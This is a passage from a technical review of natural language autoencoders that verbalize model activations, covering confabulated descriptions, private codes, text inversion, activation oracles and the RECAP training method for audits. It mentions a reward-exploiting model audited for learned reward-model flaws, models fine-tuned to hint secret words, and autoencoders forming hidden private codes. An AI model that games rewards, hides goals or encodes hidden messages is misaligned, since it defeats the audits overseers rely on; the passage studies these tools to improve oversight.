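The reconstruction moved by 1.6°, but the error grew by only about 0.06°, because cos 22° × cos 1.6° = 0.9268, the cosine of 22.06°. Similarly, someone 22 km from a town who walks 1.6 km at a right angle to the direction of the town ends up only 58 meters farther away.

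The right angle would be expected if the edit were unrelated to the existing error. The vectors have 3,584 dimensions, and two unrelated directions in a space that large are nearly always within about three degrees of perpendicular.

The effect on the reward is just as small. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cos(error), or about 0.146 for the original description. The false claim adds about 0.0008, while a light paraphrase adds about 0.024. When training compares several sampled descriptions, differences in wording will usually outweigh one wrong detail. Training therefore does little to teach the verbalizer to write "trademark" instead of "copyright", and the choice probably depends on its prior.

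An important weakness of Denamganaï's experiment is its assumption that the original descriptions were true. If the edited claim was already a confabulation, the edit replaced one false claim with another, and neither version should have an advantage. If only 30% of the claims were true before editing, an overall score of 60.2% would mean that the true version won 84% of the time in those cases. The experiment also covers only claims that a reader could check against the conversation, so it can't show how well descriptions discriminate between claims about a model's plans.

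Dingeto's audit of 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder found a similar result and shares some of the weakness. Replacing a claim with a false alternative noticeably worsened reconstruction for only about 2% of the claims. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound, because a control test succeeded only 28% of the time in detecting a topic that the activations did encode. Reconstruction held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests it depends more on the general subject than on exact wording.

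Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on stories and marketplace scenarios built from templates, so the correct content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the autoencoders developed private codes, meaning false words that the reconstruction depended on. Much of this dependence disappeared when Dingeto used a reconstructor that hadn't been trained with the verbalizer.

Denamganaï found little sign of a private code in the real autoencoder, because an outside model could paraphrase the descriptions with little damage. Like the earlier paraphrase tests, this one can't rule out a code made of false claims. Such codes may be rarer in real text than in Dingeto's templates, where a description has only a few slots to fill.

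### The philosophical objection

Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying clauses, which pick out a state of the model, from characterizing clauses, which explain what the state does. For example, a description might say that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough to reconstruct the activation, the description would score just as high without the second clause, or with a false one saying that the model is guessing the reader's social class. This argument doesn't depend on how often descriptions are false.

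Changing the model's internal state could distinguish these versions, because they predict different results. Šekrst and Geld model such a test on an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

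Characterizing clauses can affect the reconstruction. If an activation encodes a purpose, naming that purpose should improve it, and changing "reward" to "penalty" moved the reconstruction enough to affect the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld accept this but argue that the score depends on where a word moves the vector, not on whether the word is true.

They interpret the deletion experiment in the same way, arguing that related false claims matter more than unrelated ones because the wording of the related claims is closer to the activation. This is reasonable, but closeness and truth aren't entirely separate, since a description that names the wrong king from the right dynasty is closer to the truth than one about baseball.

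Their objection matters most for the audits that autoencoders are supposed to help with. Researchers can check a claim about a planned rhyme by steering, and a claim about training data by reading the data. But if a description suggests that a production model has a hidden goal, researchers may have no independent record of the model's goals to check it against.

Šekrst and Geld propose putting checkable claims and characterizing clauses in separate fields and publishing the error rate for the checkable claims alongside FVE. They would also test a sample of characterizing clauses by editing each one and seeing whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score is not evidence for the clause. If it does, a researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behavior changes as the clause implies. This would add work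 to every audit, and they report no experiment showing how many clauses would pass.

### Nearby text and the verbalizer's own knowledge

Even an accurate description may not come from the model's internal processing. The verbalizer might reconstruct the text around the activation and then rewrite or summarize it, which researchers call text inversion. It might also rely on facts from its own training. In both cases, the description could be correct without providing privileged information, meaning information that the activation holds but a reader couldn't get from the input.

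*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined these problems in earlier methods. According to Denamganaï's summary, it showed that existing tests can be solved from the input text alone, and that descriptions often reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge instead of the target model's. Denamganaï also cites later work by Audrey Anurin, who found that released natural language autoencoders act largely as summarizers. One model's reconstructor could still use another model's descriptions, though performance fell by roughly 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of the descriptions' content must therefore be information that different models extract from the same text.

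When the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, it's hard to rule out that its descriptions draw on its own knowledge rather than the activation. This affects the audit of the reward-exploiting version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The verbalizer started from that same trained model, which had learned about the reward model's flaws from invented documents, so it could have mentioned the flaws without reading them from an activation. An auditor may not mind where the information came from, but the source matters if the audit is supposed to show that descriptions are faithful.

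*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that verbalizers use the activation. The researchers fine-tuned copies of four open models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They then applied verbalizers trained only on the original models. On identical prompts that contained none of the three words, the descriptions named a copy's own secret at 12 to 25% of positions and another copy's secret at no more than 2.8%.

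Text inversion can't explain this difference because the text was the same. The verbalizer's own knowledge can't explain it either, since it had never trained on the copies. The test is probably easy, because the fine-tuning makes a single word relevant throughout the conversation, but it shows that some claims depend on information in the activation that is absent from the prompt.

Bazzani and Mossing tested a different kind of hidden information by asking Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a writer's native language or the period of a book. For nearly all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate from descriptions of its activations than from the original text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the text already contained the information, and the descriptions made it easier for the smaller model to report.

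A more direct approach uses an activation oracle, a language model that receives an activation and a question about it, such as whether the model that produced it suspects a test. Researchers train the oracle on questions whose answers they know from the original prompt. Denamganaï reports that oracles have recovered secrets that a model learned in fine-tuning and that did not appear in the conversation.

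The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Opus 4.6 and found that simply rewording questions could raise or lower scores by 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence, because a direct question, such as whether the model thinks a user is Russian, invites a plausible guess. The verbalizer still has some cues, however, because it learned during the warm start what kinds of claims a description normally contains.

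They also tried starting an oracle from a trained verbalizer. This worked better than starting from an ordinary copy of Opus 4.6, but a simpler method, first training the model to reproduce the tokens before the activation, was often about as good. That method is text inversion by design, so much of an oracle's success on these tests may come from recovering nearby text.

### Rewarding accurate claims and adding more activations

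After the usual 500 steps of reinforcement learning, Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce confabulation by training for 50 more steps in which a language model judge provided an additional reward for verifiably true claims and a penalty for verifiably false ones. Claims about the input became substantially more accurate.

The descriptions also became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had added to the activations by steering. This is expected, because such a concept needn't appear in the text, so the judge may treat a mention of it as an error. The judge could also treat a true claim about a model's hidden suspicion as an error. Results on the other tests did not get meaningfully worse.

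When Bazzani and Mossing applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. A vague claim is less likely to be false, so a reward for accuracy can encourage the same broad wording that makes neuron labels uninformative. Applying the reward for only a short time limits this problem.

They also gave the verbalizer more information. The standard verbalizer reads one layer at one position, while one of their versions reads 28 layers. The 28-layer version was better at detecting concepts added at an early layer and at finding secret words that are clearer in early layers. Another version also receives a weighted combination of activations from earlier positions, which made it better at dating books. A version with both changes and the brief accuracy reward beat the standard autoencoder on most tests.

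Performance didn't improve on two tests: guessing a blogger's age and deciding whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The second test depends on what the model would have done without the hint, and a single run's activations may contain little information about that.

Longer training doesn't reliably fix the problem either. On average across 12 runs, covering four versions of the autoencoder, performance at naming math techniques and dating books declined after the first 100 steps. Meanwhile, recovery of secret words and steered concepts kept improving. Stopping early to preserve one ability may therefore mean missing gains in another.

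### Choosing which tokens to describe

Describing every token is impractical for long transcripts, since a released verbalizer writes about 130 tokens for each activation. Torrielli and colleagues studied which positions are worth describing. They generated 4.7 million descriptions and had a language model judge whether each was about the threat an auditor would look for, such as a hidden instruction in a document.

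In 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, a simple predictor that uses only a token's position and its role in the chat ranked positions better than the best individual signal from the model's computation. On three of the four datasets, describing 5% of positions preserved 95.8% of the success rate from describing all of them.

The method succeeds here if it produces a description about the threat, accurate or not. In one dataset, the system prompt told the model to protect an access code, and descriptions of the model following this instruction also counted as relevant. The method therefore makes an audit less work, but it doesn't reduce confabulation. It could make confabulations harder to notice if the selected positions are far apart, because an auditor can't then see whether a claim recurs at nearby tokens. Describing the neighbors of any position whose description contains an alarming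 claim would restore that check with modest extra work.

Bazzani and Mossing reduce the computation needed in a different way, by averaging activations over as many as 256 positions and describing the average. This works well for information that is present throughout a long span, such as signs that a model is making up a record, but poorly for a secret word that is clearest at the start of the model's answer, because the other positions dilute it.

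### Training the target model to be readable

A better verbalizer can't reliably report a detail that the activation doesn't contain. Dingeto therefore changes the target model. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear predictors during the model's training. Each predictor reads an activation and tries to recover information that developers have chosen in advance, such as whether a particular word appeared in the recent text. The loss becomes

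loss = language modeling loss + w × prediction loss

where w sets how strongly training favors keeping that information readable. The predictors use facts about the text as targets, so a fluent but false description can't satisfy them.

Dingeto had first tried two repairs that failed. Training the target model to produce activations closer to their reconstructions erased information that the reconstructions had already lost. Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction changed how it grouped claims into sentences, but an independent audit found no increase in the share of such claims.

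With RECAP, new autoencoders tested on the template texts correctly stated nearly all of the chosen information, and the private codes disappeared. The language modeling loss rose by only 0.001 nats, the unit for losses measured with natural logarithms.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. RECAP raised the share of a verbalizer's stated context words that were correct from 6% to between 44 and 46%. A new probe on the same activations was more reliable than the verbalizer's text. Given one true and one false claim from the verbalizer, it ranked the true one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. The probe still detected most false claims after an adversary had edited descriptions to raise their reconstruction scores.

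The model's loss rises more when it must keep more information readable. For 64 chosen words, the loss rose by 0.010 nats (about 1% higher perplexity), which is too small to distinguish from zero. For 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats (roughly 15 to 22% higher perplexity). The benefit fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless developers keep using the predictors.

RECAP can't be added to a finished model without more training. It also covers only information that developers thought to include, so it is a poor substitute for free text when an auditor doesn't yet know what to look for. Finally, it guarantees only that an activation contains the information. When Dingeto changed the relevant activations, the model's behavior barely changed, so a true and readable claim may still describe something the model hardly uses.
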